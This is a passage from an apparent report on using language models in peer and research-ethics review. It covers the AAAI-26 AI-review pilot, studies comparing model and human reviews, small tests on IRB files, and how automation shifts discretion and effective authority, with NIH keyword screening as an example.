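With *r* at 0.5, a second rater raises reliability to 0.67 and a third to 0.75. But reliability here means only that the ratings are stable. If all the raters mark down qualitative research, their shared prejudice raises the calculated reliability. In that study, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed more closely with one another than with human experts, so the models probably shared some tendencies that the experts lacked.

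### The AAAI-26 pilot

Conferences have tested automated reviews far more thoroughly than ethics boards have. Submissions to AAAI-26 roughly doubled in a year to more than 30,000. The organisers recruited over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before, and added a language model to the review process. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built the system and report its results in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*.

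Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. The system produced all of them in less than a day for under a dollar per paper. OpenAI, a conference sponsor, donated the credits that paid for them.

The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked in stages. It first converted each PDF into plain text with marked-up equations and tables, because early trials showed that the model misread these in the PDF alone. Five passes then looked for different kinds of fault:

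1. *Story:* whether the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the evidence fit together.
2. *Presentation:* whether a researcher could follow the paper.
3. *Evaluations:* whether the experiments, comparisons and statistics supported the claims.
4. *Correctness:* whether the equations, proofs and algorithms held up.
5. *Significance:* how the work compared with what others had published.

The model could run code in the third and fourth passes and search the web in the fifth. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and rewrote it. A second model screened the results for problems such as offensive language or revealed identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

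The reviews contained almost no invented references, perhaps the best-known fault of language models. A checking tool flagged ten of the 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 reviews. Biswas and colleagues looked up the ten and found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

The organisers also invited authors and committee members to fill in a questionnaire about each human and AI review. They received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 concerned AI reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to +2. On average, AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine dimensions. The table gives the five largest advantages and the three disadvantages.

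| Dimension | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors accurately | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Making technical errors in the review itself | 0.22 worse |
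| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Respondents thought the AI reviews found more faults but also raised more false alarms and were worse at identifying which faults mattered.

The pooled figures may exaggerate these differences, because authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors gave every review a 0 and committee members gave every review a 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human ones 0.35, even though each group rated both kinds the same. Biswas and colleagues analysed the groups separately and found that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the preference is probably real.

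Authors also had a reason to like the AI reviews that had little to do with quality, since only the human reviews came with a score that could get a paper rejected. But disappointment over rejection cannot fully explain their preference, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. In 320 written comments, the most frequent complaint specific to the pilot was that the reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. Others complained of nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of particular fields. Biswas and colleagues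 accept these weaknesses and consider length the easiest to fix.

A survey of preferences cannot show whether the conference accepted the right papers, because readers may prefer a detailed, courteous review that misses a decisive flaw. Every paper in full review received an AI review, so there was also no comparison group without one.

To measure fault-finding more directly, Biswas and colleagues had a language model make 783 separate edits to 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Each edit introduced a fault, such as a missing comparison with a rival method. Another model judged whether the review of each altered paper identified the planted fault. The full system caught 64% of the faults, against 43% for a single prompt asking for a review. It caught about three-quarters of the faults in correctness and evaluations, but only 45% of those in significance. The specialised significance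 pass had caught 53%, so the final review omitted some faults that the system had found.

This benchmark measures only recall, so a review could do well on it by objecting to almost everything. Some of the planted faults were also barely faults. Two people checked a sample of 35 and agreed that 22 deserved a mention in a review, so missing some of the others may have been good judgement. The benchmark shows that a staged system beats a simple prompt, but it can't show whether the system beats a person because no human reviewers took the same test.

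### Reviewers working with software

A trial at ICLR 2025, another large AI conference, used randomisation to address the lack of a comparison group. Thakkar and colleagues, who published the trial in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, had language models give reviewers feedback on their reports. The models did not write official reviews. Reviewers who seek out AI help may be keener or busier than those who do not, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Random assignment avoids this problem, so the trial can show how feedback affects a report. Finding out whether the conference then picks better papers would need a separate measure. An IRB could easily copy the design by choosing at random which members' written comments receive feedback.

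Livaudais and Iourovitski's *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, presented at the Peer Review Congress, compared reviews by people, by software and by the two together. They recruited 133 participants in 2024 and used 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning. Sixty participants wrote reviews, and the other 73 rated reviews from 0 to 5.

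| Tool | Tool alone | Tool with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Symby | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Humans alone scored 3.3, so each combination did better than either the person or the tool alone, though the gain with Claude was very small. The highest score went to Symby, a tool from the company where Livaudais and Iourovitski work. They disclose that their research may lead to commercial products.

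Raters' beliefs about whether AI was involved also affected the scores. Livaudais and Iourovitski told half of the raters that AI might be involved, and these raters gave an average score of 3.0, compared with 3.7 from the others. This 0.7 gap is nearly as large as the 0.9 gap between humans alone and the best combination. The informed raters could not reliably tell which reviews came from AI. At AAAI-26, every respondent knew which review came from AI, so attitudes to AI probably influenced those ratings too. Those attitudes could have raised or lowered the ratings, since 58% of respondents had expected the AI reviews to be useful.

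### Comparing the reviews themselves

Researchers can also check whether a model's scores and criticisms match those of human reviewers, instead of surveying people's opinions. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, did this for 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers in the journal *Nature Communications*. They sought out the version of each paper that the human reviewers had seen, because a later version may already have fixed the faults the reviewers pointed out. They generated reviews with GPT-5 and two models that anyone can download, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL.

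The models were far too generous, giving the ICLR papers average scores of 6.8 (GPT-5) and 7.9 (the other two), compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. A committee could correct for generosity if the models ranked the papers sensibly, and GPT-5 partly did, as its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score. Llama's scores were useless for ranking, averaging 8.00 for the papers that ICLR accepted and 8.03 for those it rejected. Its written reviews were just as enthusiastic, with phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 out of 50. These results support AAAI's decision to leave scores out of its AI reviews, which also came from GPT-5.

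To compare the criticisms, Fichtl and colleagues had a newer model split every review into separate concerns and match them across reviews. At ICLR, GPT-5's reviews recovered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while one human's review recovered 27% of those raised by the others. But GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 words per review and the humans about 450. When Fichtl and colleagues limited each review to the number of concerns a typical human raised, most of GPT-5's advantage disappeared.

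Across both venues, GPT-5 covered 46% of the concerns classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended and 12% of the minor ones. This suggests that it can partly distinguish important concerns from minor ones, which is hard to reconcile with the AAAI complaint about nitpicking. Both could be true if GPT-5 finds many of the serious problems but also adds many small ones of its own. The study cannot show whether this is the case, because nobody checked whether the concerns that only a model raised were real faults that the humans missed or false alarms.

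On a measure of text specificity, Llama's and Qwen's reviews scored lower than human reviews at ICLR, while GPT-5's scored higher and referred more often to particular figures, sections and equations. GPT-5 also judged overall quality, giving its own ICLR reviews 6.7 out of 7 and the human ones 3.5. Fichtl and colleagues warn that it may favour text like its own. It also gave Llama's reviews 3.5, the same as the human ones, although Llama could not tell accepted papers from rejected ones. Offices should consider this before buying a review tool based on one overall quality score.

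Some newer models are less generous. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 ICLR 2026 papers, split equally between rejected papers, posters and talks, which are a greater honour than posters. Gemini scored all three groups higher than human reviewers did. GPT-5.4 and Claude matched the human scores for rejected papers and posters but scored talks lower. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but only the human scores distinguished talks from posters.

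The comparison favours the human reviewers because their scores helped determine the decisions used as the benchmark. It may also favour the models. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had to remove the conference's decision from the PDFs before giving them to the models, which suggests that at least some accepted papers were final versions, revised after review. If so, the models may have distinguished accepted papers by their polish rather than their quality.

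These findings apply only partly to ethics review. The tests show that models can read long technical documents and produce many relevant criticisms, and reviewing an ethics file also requires these abilities. But conference reviewers judge whether a claim is well supported, while an IRB judges whether researchers may expose people to a risk, and the facts it needs may not be in the file.

### Tests on ethics files

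The ethics-review tests are much smaller and mostly concern simpler tasks. Fukataki and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o extract a study's aims, design and risks from its protocol and consent form, and one assessor compared each output with the original documents. GPT-4o described the aims and background accurately in eight of ten trials and GPT-4 in three; the other descriptions were partly accurate. Both models were fully accurate on the design, risks and benefits in every trial.

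These are good results, but on a narrow task. Fukataki and colleagues state that they did not test the models' ability to judge a study against ethical criteria, and they did not compare the results with a board's own assessment. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a substantial failure rate. A model that fails one time in four would still succeed ten times in a row in about 6% of attempts (0.75 to the tenth power). Small extraction errors can also matter. In one example, the model shortened "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab". In Japanese drug names, BS marks a biosimilar, a close copy of an original biological drug, so the summary no longer identified the right product.

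*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, a preprint, tested whether three models could check participant information sheets for trials against the standards of the UK's Health Research Authority, a task that office staff do every day. The researchers used six trial applications and 32 standard questions, and two assessors rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and had the fewest hallucinations. It took about seven minutes per application, while Microsoft's Copilot took 23. The assessors rated 78% of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 57% of GPT-4o's and 45% of Copilot's. An office whose institution already pays for Copilot therefore cannot assume that it will perform as well as the best tool in a published test.

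Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan came closer to testing judgement. They gave ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard ten case studies of problems an IRB might face. The tools identified vulnerable groups and conflicts of interest and suggested corrective steps. The study compared the answers with guidelines on good clinical practice, but Hosseini and colleagues object that it did not evaluate the quality of the assessments. They also point out that the tools assessed risk incompletely or inconsistently, and that none handled quorum reliably. A board can easily correct errors about quorum by looking up the rule, but poor risk assessment is more serious because assessing risk is a board's main purpose.

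Kwon and colleagues surveyed 42 IRB chatbots and tested even simpler abilities, such as describing an IRB's role. A chatbot that can do this may still review a protocol badly. According to Hosseini and colleagues, as of January 2026 no published report had assessed whether the customised chatbots sold or shared as IRB reviewers were valid or reliable.

In *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj gave two trained ethicists and two language models a research proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online. One ethicist raised five issues and the other ten, but they shared only three: biased data, privacy and the children's vulnerability. One ethicist doubted that the study involved human subjects, and the university's IRB had already classed it as exempt. Hey and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7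 Sonnet five times each and concluded that such models can already offer researchers valuable support.

That conclusion rests on a single proposal, and the ethicists' disagreement is more informative. If one ethicist's list were the answer key, the other would score 30% or 60%, depending on whose list was used. A model with the same score might be as good as a trained ethicist or might have missed everything important. Hey and colleagues accept that there is no fully objective standard for a good ethics review, and that the number of issues raised is a poor guide, since a sound proposal may deserve none. Some researchers respond to the lack of right answers by measuring only agreement. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, an audit of models' advice on medical cases, measured how stable each model was and how often the models agreed, but explicitly did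 not assess whether the advice was ethically correct.

Newer models have replaced every model named in these ethics-review tests, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Bard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the tests used a model released in 2026. Current models would very likely make fewer mistakes in extraction and routine checks, where even the older ones did well. It is harder to infer whether they are better at weighing risks, because the tests barely measured this.

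### Parts of quality without measurements

The largest gap in the ethics tests is that none of these studies counted how often a model raised an ethical objection that an experienced board would dismiss. An author can rebut or ignore a mistaken objection in a conference review, but one that gets into an IRB's decision letter becomes a condition of approval, and the researcher may have to rewrite the protocol to satisfy it.

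No one has measured how well automated reviews fit local circumstances either, though this would be easy to test. An evaluator could submit the nurses' focus-group protocol twice, once set in a large city and once in a town with a single hospital, where the participants would almost certainly know one another. A good review of the second version would object to the group format. A model that returned the same review both times would be consistent but wrong about one version. Some local facts don't appear in the documents, so this kind of test can't cover them. Fukataki and colleagues note, for instance, that software cannot replace a site visit.

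There is also no evidence on whether automated review leads to better determinations or protects participants from harm. Serious harm in approved studies is rare, so a single board would need many years of records to detect a change. But few such measurements exist for human boards either, which weakens confident claims on both sides. For example, critics who believe that committees catch problems that software misses usually have no data on how many problems committees catch.

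The most practical way to compare automated reviews with board reviews is to use planted faults. Researchers could take approved protocols, add known ethical faults and give the altered files to ordinary boards and to current models. A separate panel, not told who wrote each review, would judge the objections that did not match a planted fault, so that the test measured false alarms as well as recall. Experienced board members, including non-scientists, should first agree on which faults are worth catching, because both AAAI checkers considered only 22 of the 35 planted faults in their sample worth raising.

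## Discretion and where it goes when review is automated

Review rules often leave more than one answer open, so two experienced reviewers can disagree about whether a fault is worth raising without either being wrong. Discretion is the room to choose among those answers. Committees may well lose some of it when review is automated, as critics often fear. The choices then usually pass to someone who makes them once, in advance, for a large number of cases.

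### What discretion is

In 1967, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained discretion with the example of a sergeant picking men for a patrol. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men has what Dworkin called weak discretion. He has to use judgement because experience is hard to compare, but the order sets a standard and he can get it wrong. He has strong discretion if he is told to take any five men, because no standard determines his choice, though he can still be criticised for choosing from personal motives.

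Most of an IRB's discretion is weak. A board that decides whether a study would be practicable without a consent waiver, for example, applies a standard that it did not choose and can misapply. The chair has something closer to strong discretion when choosing which of several equally experienced members will conduct an expedited review. When a program takes over a decision governed by a standard, people can at least try to test whether it meets that standard, but without one the program can only carry out the preferences of whoever configured it.

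The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis defines discretion more broadly, as an official's freedom "to make a choice among possible courses of action and inaction" within the effective limits of the official's authority (quoted in Goldsmith and Yang, 2025, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*). Because the definition depends on effective limits, an official whose work nobody checks has more discretion than the rules grant, and one who must write a memo to justify an unusual choice has less.

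Discretion is easy to confuse with error, arbitrariness and bias. Suppose one board requires individual interviews for the nurses in the earlier example, and another allows the focus groups if everyone signs a confidentiality agreement. Both may be using their discretion properly. A board that marks the study exempt when it fits no exempt category has made an error, because the rules don't allow that outcome. If members approve the study because they want to go home, their decision is arbitrary, since the reason has nothing to do with the study. If they are consistently stricter with focus groups than with equally risky surveys, they are biased. Discretion allows arbitrary and biased decisions, which is a good reason to limit it, but it also lets a board respond sensibly to a study that the rule-makers did not foresee.

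### From street level to system level

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have too many cases, their rules are often vague or contradictory, and their managers cannot watch them closely. They cope by developing routines, and Lipsky argued that these routines become the policy the public actually gets. If the law entitles every applicant to an individual assessment but a welfare worker has ten minutes per case, the policy in practice is a ten-minute assessment. The specialist who sorts files in an IRB office is in a similar position.

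In 2002, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers were moving this discretion from the officials who handle cases to the people who set the programs' rules. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official handles the case and decides it. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official still handles the case but works through a program whose questions and fixed options steer the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program settles routine cases by itself, and the remaining staff build it, manage it or answer questions from the public. Their examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Someone still had to decide how the grants program would treat students whose parents had separated, for example, but that decision now applied to every such student.

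The thesis fits student grants and speeding fines better than research ethics. A grant depends largely on facts such as income and enrolment, and a fine on a recorded speed, whereas an IRB has to weigh risks to people. The Common Rule also leaves the determination to a board. The Chat-IRB design would therefore create something like a screen-level board, whose members decide after reading a preliminary report. Intake and triage could become system-level.

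Goldsmith and Yang similarly expect AI in city government to redistribute discretion across levels of an organisation, though their paper is conceptual, with illustrative cases. In Brazil's environmental military police, officers moved from face-to-face policing to work with data analysis and GPS tools, which let their commanders follow and evaluate them on dashboards. In Switzerland, employability scores nudged job-centre caseworkers towards clients who were easier to place, although helping those who were harder to place was the fairer goal. Judges in Pennsylvania often disregarded scores predicting reoffending because they did not understand how the tool worked.

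In a more encouraging case, the Swedish city of Malmö automated routine work on social assistance and used the time saved to meet clients more often. Goldsmith and Yang hope that AI will give officials more discretion and managers more oversight at the same time, but they support this with a diagram, not measurements. One study they cite describes a Dutch system for allocating subsidies that recorded what social workers decided but not how much discretion they had used. An IRB's log could have the same gap if it listed 600 studies as expedited without showing which 30 were close calls.

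### Setting the threshold for full-board review

Suppose an IRB office handles 700 submissions a year and buys software to help triage those that don't legally require full-board review. For each protocol, the software estimates the probability that the full board would catch a serious problem that a single reviewer would miss. Protocols above a threshold go to the full board, and the rest go to one reviewer. For the nurses' focus groups protocol, the software estimates a probability of 7%.

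With the threshold at 5%, the software sends 120 studies a year to the full board, or ten per monthly meeting. At 10%, it sends 60, or five per meeting, and the focus groups go to a single reviewer. Whoever changes the setting moves 60 studies a year between full-board and single-reviewer review without reading any of them.

The threshold also puts a price on mistakes. Let *p* be the estimated probability, *L* the harm of missing a serious problem and *C* the cost of a full-board review, including the delay. Sending a study to the full board is worthwhile if

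*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*

A 5% threshold implies that a missed problem is 20 times as bad as the burden of one full-board review, while a 10% threshold implies that it is only 10 times as bad. A manager who chose 10% simply because the board has time for five of these studies at each meeting would halve the weight given to missed problems, perhaps without realising it.

Before the software arrived, specialists and chairs made this trade-off separately for each file. One of them might have been especially careful with the nurses because someone at the local hospital had recently lost a job over gossip. Now one person makes the trade-off for everybody. That person could be the board's chair, but could equally be an office manager or an engineer at the vendor whose default setting nobody changed. The question of who should make the trade-off belongs in the discussion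 of participatory development.

Some discretion has moved to whoever set the threshold and whoever decided what counted as a serious problem in the examples used to train the software. At Arlington, the IRB staff who wrote the sorting conditions kept much of this discretion, but applicants gained some through the tick-box for risk.

One advantage of a threshold is that a board can publish it, argue about it, and check what happened to the studies just below it. It is much harder to find out how cautious each of six specialists has been. A single reviewer can still refer a study upwards, but this safeguard does not cover most of the studies that the software marks exempt.

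### When following precedent takes less work

Software can also shift discretion even when the board still makes every decision. Chat-IRB's consistency check would prompt members to justify decisions that depart from past ones, but not decisions that follow them.

Suppose the board allowed a focus-group study like the nurses' last year, and writing a justification for requiring individual interviews now takes 15 minutes. Members who think individual interviews are much safer will write it, but those who think they are only slightly safer may decide, near the end of a long meeting, that it is not worth the trouble. The board will therefore tend to follow the earlier decision in close cases, although no rule requires it to. The Common Rule requires the board to judge whether this study meets the criteria for approval, not whether it resembles an earlier one.

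The effect can also compound. Suppose the board approved last year's study by three votes to two, and follows that decision for five similar studies in each of the next four years. The software will then report 21 approvals and no departures. A new member would reasonably take this as the board's settled view, even though members properly argued the question only once and nearly decided the other way. If the first decision had imposed a needlessly strict requirement, 20 more researchers would have had to meet it.

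Joel Seah addressed a version of this concern in an interview about the proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues. He prefers to call the stored decisions "decision summaries", because "precedent" could suggest that they bind the board. He thinks boards should be able to depart from past decisions for good reasons, as judges can, and to disregard those they now consider mistaken. He also recommends regular audits for bias, with a warning label on any biased decisions that stay in the database.

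This is a good answer to the worry that old decisions will formally bind the board, but the problem here is the extra work, and a different name does not reduce it. Seah himself lists prompts for "additional justifications" among the tool's more substantive uses. A board could ask for a sentence of reasons whether it follows the earlier decision or departs from it, or show members the earlier cases only after a provisional vote. Storing the vote and the discussion with each decision would also help members tell contested cases from easy ones.

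Some extra work for departures is justified, though. A researcher whose colleague got approval for nearly the same study deserves to know why the board treated hers differently. The law already requires a board to give written reasons when it disapproves a study, but not when it approves one. However, regulators adopted that requirement in a public rule, while a software designer could create a similar requirement for departures when deciding which boxes on a screen are compulsory.

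Seah also suggests a national database of anonymised decisions from many boards, which could help them agree on a reasonable level of protection. It could show when a board is far stricter than the rest, although Seah accepts that local history or culture may justify the strictness. If every board's software checked decisions against this database, a board would have to do extra work to depart from other boards' decisions as well as its own earlier ones. Some of its discretion would pass to the majority of boards nationally, even though they never voted together on a standard.

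### The case against discretion

Any defense of discretion has to account for how differently people use it. Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026), in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, interviewed 27 area chairs who had served at the AI conference ICLR and found no standard way of doing the job. Fourteen chairs used their seniority and networks in making decisions, and they tended to review papers themselves and argue for promising ones. Others avoided reading submissions or giving their own opinions, and tried to judge the reviews impartially. Some reported spending about ten minutes per paper, while others spent between 45 minutes and several hours.

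The chairs also settled disagreements differently. Eighteen gave more weight to long, detailed reviews by people who took part in the discussion, five relied on reviewers whose expertise was closest to the paper, and three used the authors' replies to judge the reviews. Five worried about whether they should ever overrule reviewers. One chair might therefore accept an unusual paper with two lukewarm reviews while another rejected it, without either breaking a rule.

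The interviews show a range of practices but not how common each one is. Arous and colleagues emailed 540 former chairs, and only about 5% took part. The interviews took place in August and September 2023, so the chairs' views on AI tools are out of date. Their habits, though, probably changed more slowly than the software.

The researchers showed the chairs a mock-up of a tool that scored each review on clarity, consistency and tone. Some chairs said they would use the scores to give certain reviews more or less weight. A chair who did so would be replacing their own view of what makes a review trustworthy with the designer's, which did not include expertise. Several chairs asked for ways to add signals such as reviewers' expertise or to adjust the scoring to their own assessments. These changes would return some of the choice to the chairs, but would also preserve much of the variation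 that makes discretion look unfair.

Variation among chairs does lead to unequal treatment. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, gave 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The Chat-IRB paper describes the same problem in the uneven triage among IRBs.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation "noise" and distinguish it from bias, which is an average error in one direction. The two add up in a simple way:

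average squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the correct risk rating for the nurses' study is 50 out of 100, and three reviewers rate it 30, 50 and 70. Their average is correct, so they have no bias, but their average squared error is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3, or about 267. A program that always rates the study 60 has a bias of ten and no noise, so its average squared error is 100, which is lower than the reviewers' despite its bias.

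This is a serious argument for automation that defenders of human judgement too often ignore. But the formula treats overestimates and underestimates of risk as equally bad when they are the same size, although underestimates are much more dangerous for participants. It also assumes that there is a correct rating. If the standard allows a range of answers, some of the variation is legitimate discretion, not error. A program's bias also affects every similar study in the same way, so researchers who use a method it underrates would lose out each time. And an IRB can reduce noise without software, for instance by agreeing on worked examples of minimal risk.

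### Information outside the file

Discretion is most valuable when people have relevant information that the software lacks. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for evidence of this among academic advisers at Georgia State University. They used data from a randomised trial of a programme that combined software warnings about struggling students with regular reviews of degree plans and timely help. The university assigned 520 students to the programme and 517 to standard advising.

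After four years, students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher and had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. These are the effects of the whole programme, including its more generous staffing, with one adviser for about 150 students, compared with one for about 300 at the university generally. None of the ten other institutions in the trial had significant positive effects, which the original evaluators partly blamed on problems with implementation.

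These averages do not isolate the advisers' contribution. Schechtman and colleagues did not have the software's risk scores, so they could not see when an adviser had departed from them. Instead, they tested whether advisers' actions were related to students' later results in ways that administrative data could not explain. They paired students with nearly identical records at enrolment and repeatedly swapped the advisers' actions at random within each pair. If the actions neither drew on extra information nor had any effect, the swapped data should match the students' results about as well as the real data did.

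For five of the 20 types of action, chance was unlikely to explain the link between the action and students' results. These five types made up 67% of advisers' actions. But such a link does not prove that advisers used expertise. For example, students whose advisers recommended a schedule were more likely to return the next term, but students who ask about next term's schedule probably intend to return anyway. Three of the five types predicted worse results, including telling a student to make an appointment. The advisers' notes suggest a harmless explanation, since advisers often told students to make an appointment when they had missed meetings or had trouble at home.

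The notes are more persuasive than the statistics. Two students wanted to postpone a maths course. One was struggling, had thought about the problem and planned to take it in the summer, so the adviser supported the withdrawal. The other just wanted a break from maths and needed more credits, so the adviser urged the student to take the course on time. A rule that treated both requests alike would have served one student badly.

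An IRB has less of this advantage because its members mostly read the same documents the software would. They gain it when one of them knows the hospital or calls the researcher to ask how recruitment will work. Boards that want to defend their discretion on these grounds could record how often such knowledge changes a decision.

People who have extra information may not use it fairly. Schechtman and colleagues cite research on Kentucky judges, who were more likely to override a low-risk score for Black defendants than for white defendants. They also cite research on child-welfare call screeners, who adjusted their responses to risk scores in ways that reduced racial disparities. The freedom to override a score made both results possible, so an institution needs to look at the pattern of overrides as well as their number.

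### NIH's search for phrases

NIH is a current example of choice moving up a hierarchy. In August 2025, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya ordered a review of all the agency's grants against a new statement of priorities, and wrote that there was no list of banned words. NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’* later described internal guidance for carrying out the review. A "computational text analysis tool" first searches each project for terms that may conflict with the administration's priorities. If it finds any, staff must evaluate the project by hand, and the project gets no new funding until they have dealt with every conflict. If a project is fully out of line with the priorities and staff cannot renegotiate it, they must terminate the award.

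According to NOTUS, one of NIH's institutes maintains the tool, but it was unclear who helped develop it or which terms it searches for. A government spokesperson did not answer when asked whether it uses AI. The tool may be no more than a word search, but even that would shift discretion away from the specialist staff who used to judge whether a project suited NIH's priorities by reading it. Whoever picks the search phrases now determines which projects need defending.

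Government Executive's *Highly problematic for a thousand reasons* (2026) describes the process mainly through the account of one unnamed programme director. Since early 2026, staff at the director's institute have had to certify that grant documents do not contain terms the tool has flagged, though they have never received the list. The director and some colleagues compiled their own from words that had caused trouble before. If the tool flags "diverse perspectives", staff can write a justification for "diverse", or the researcher can change the phrase to "various perspectives". As with the consistency check, only one option takes extra work, in this case the justification, so the phrase will probably be changed whenever nobody feels strongly about it. People who do not know the list may also avoid more words than they need to.

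The guidance NOTUS obtained tells staff to renegotiate the substance of projects, not just change words, while the programme director describes swapping one word for a synonym. Both accounts could be accurate, since busy staff may turn a demanding instruction into a quick routine, much as Lipsky would predict. NIH told Government Executive that it relies on longstanding review processes and that scientific merit is among the factors in its funding decisions. It did not respond when asked which official has the final say on a flagged grant.

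This guidance at least required staff to look at flagged projects. In an earlier round of cancellations, agencies used keywords with even less individual judgement. Higher Ed Dive's *Inside the federal keyword lists that canceled billions in research funding* reports that, in a case over grants to University of California researchers, NIH and three other agencies told the court they had used keyword lists and general criteria instead of assessing each grant. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Ctrl+F*, NIH cancelled an $800,000 study of discrimination and health among older gay men because its title contained "structural racism".

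At another agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency submitted grants to ChatGPT, according to *US keywords*, a compilation of the phrases that federal bodies have reportedly searched for. They asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and required an answer beginning with yes or no. The words "at all" set the threshold about as low as possible. Asking whether the projects "mainly" related to DEI would probably have spared many of them. A federal court later declared the mass termination of the grants unlawful and unconstitutional, but the ruling concerned the termination as a whole and does not show that using ChatGPT was itself illegal.

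The software is only partly responsible for this, because the administration's priorities came first and the searches made them easy to apply to thousands of grants. NIH is also considering a change that would give its officials more discretion without any new software. Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026) explains that, under a proposal from August, panel members would still score applications, but officials and applicants would see only which of three categories an application fell into. "Most competitive" would cover the top 25%. An official could then fund an application near the bottom of that group ahead of the panel's favourite, and nobody could tell from the reported results. NIH is taking comments until 13 October 2026.

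## Formal and effective authority

An IRB can vote on every full-board study and still have little control over which studies are approved. If members approve whatever a preliminary report recommends because they have no time to check it, their vote only formalizes the report's recommendation.

The classic account is Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real or effective authority, actual control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over a company's board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives may in turn rubber-stamp their own divisions' projects. In another example, close to the situation of a review committee, the outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished.

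### Why a sensible committee checks less

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior can investigate a question or accept a subordinate's suggestion. Suppose the superior is a committee and the subordinate is an adviser, human or software. Let *E* be the probability that the committee works out the best decision for itself, and *e* the probability that the adviser has a recommendation to offer. The best decision is worth 1 to the committee, and the adviser's recommendation is worth *α* on average, which is less than 1 because the adviser sometimes favours something else. The committee's payoff is

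*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* − cost of effort

If the cost of effort is *E*²/2, the payoff is highest when *E* = 1 − *eα*. The committee should therefore investigate less as the adviser becomes more useful. The table uses invented numbers, with *α* = 0.8. Each row leaves out the cases in which neither side has an answer.

| Situation | Committee works out the answer | Adviser's recommendation settles it |
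|---|---|---|
| Adviser has a recommendation in 50% of cases | 60% | 20% |
| Adviser has one in 95% of cases | 24% | 72% |
| The same adviser, but twice as many files | 12% | 84% |

The committee in this example can defer to the adviser without being lazy or gullible. It could overrule the adviser at any time, but checking takes more effort than accepting, and a heavier caseload makes each check more burdensome. Aghion and Tirole expect urgent decisions to have a similar effect.

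The committee can even benefit from losing control. In the example, its payoff rises from 0.58 with the first adviser to 0.79 with the second. But the committee has to know how good the recommendations are. If it believes they are worth 0.8 when they are really worth 0.4, it still investigates only 24% of cases and its payoff is 0.50, lower than with the first adviser. An IRB will rarely know how much the recommendations are worth for an unusual type of study. The model also assumes that a bad decision hurts the committee, whereas an IRB's mistakes mostly hurt research participants.

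The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model has personal motives, such as a better career. Software has none, but its recommendations can still differ from what a board would want, because they reflect old decisions in the training data or settings that a vendor chose. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping from choosing to leave minor matters to a subordinate. For example, a board gives up no important control by letting software check whether consent forms have page numbers.

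### Automation bias

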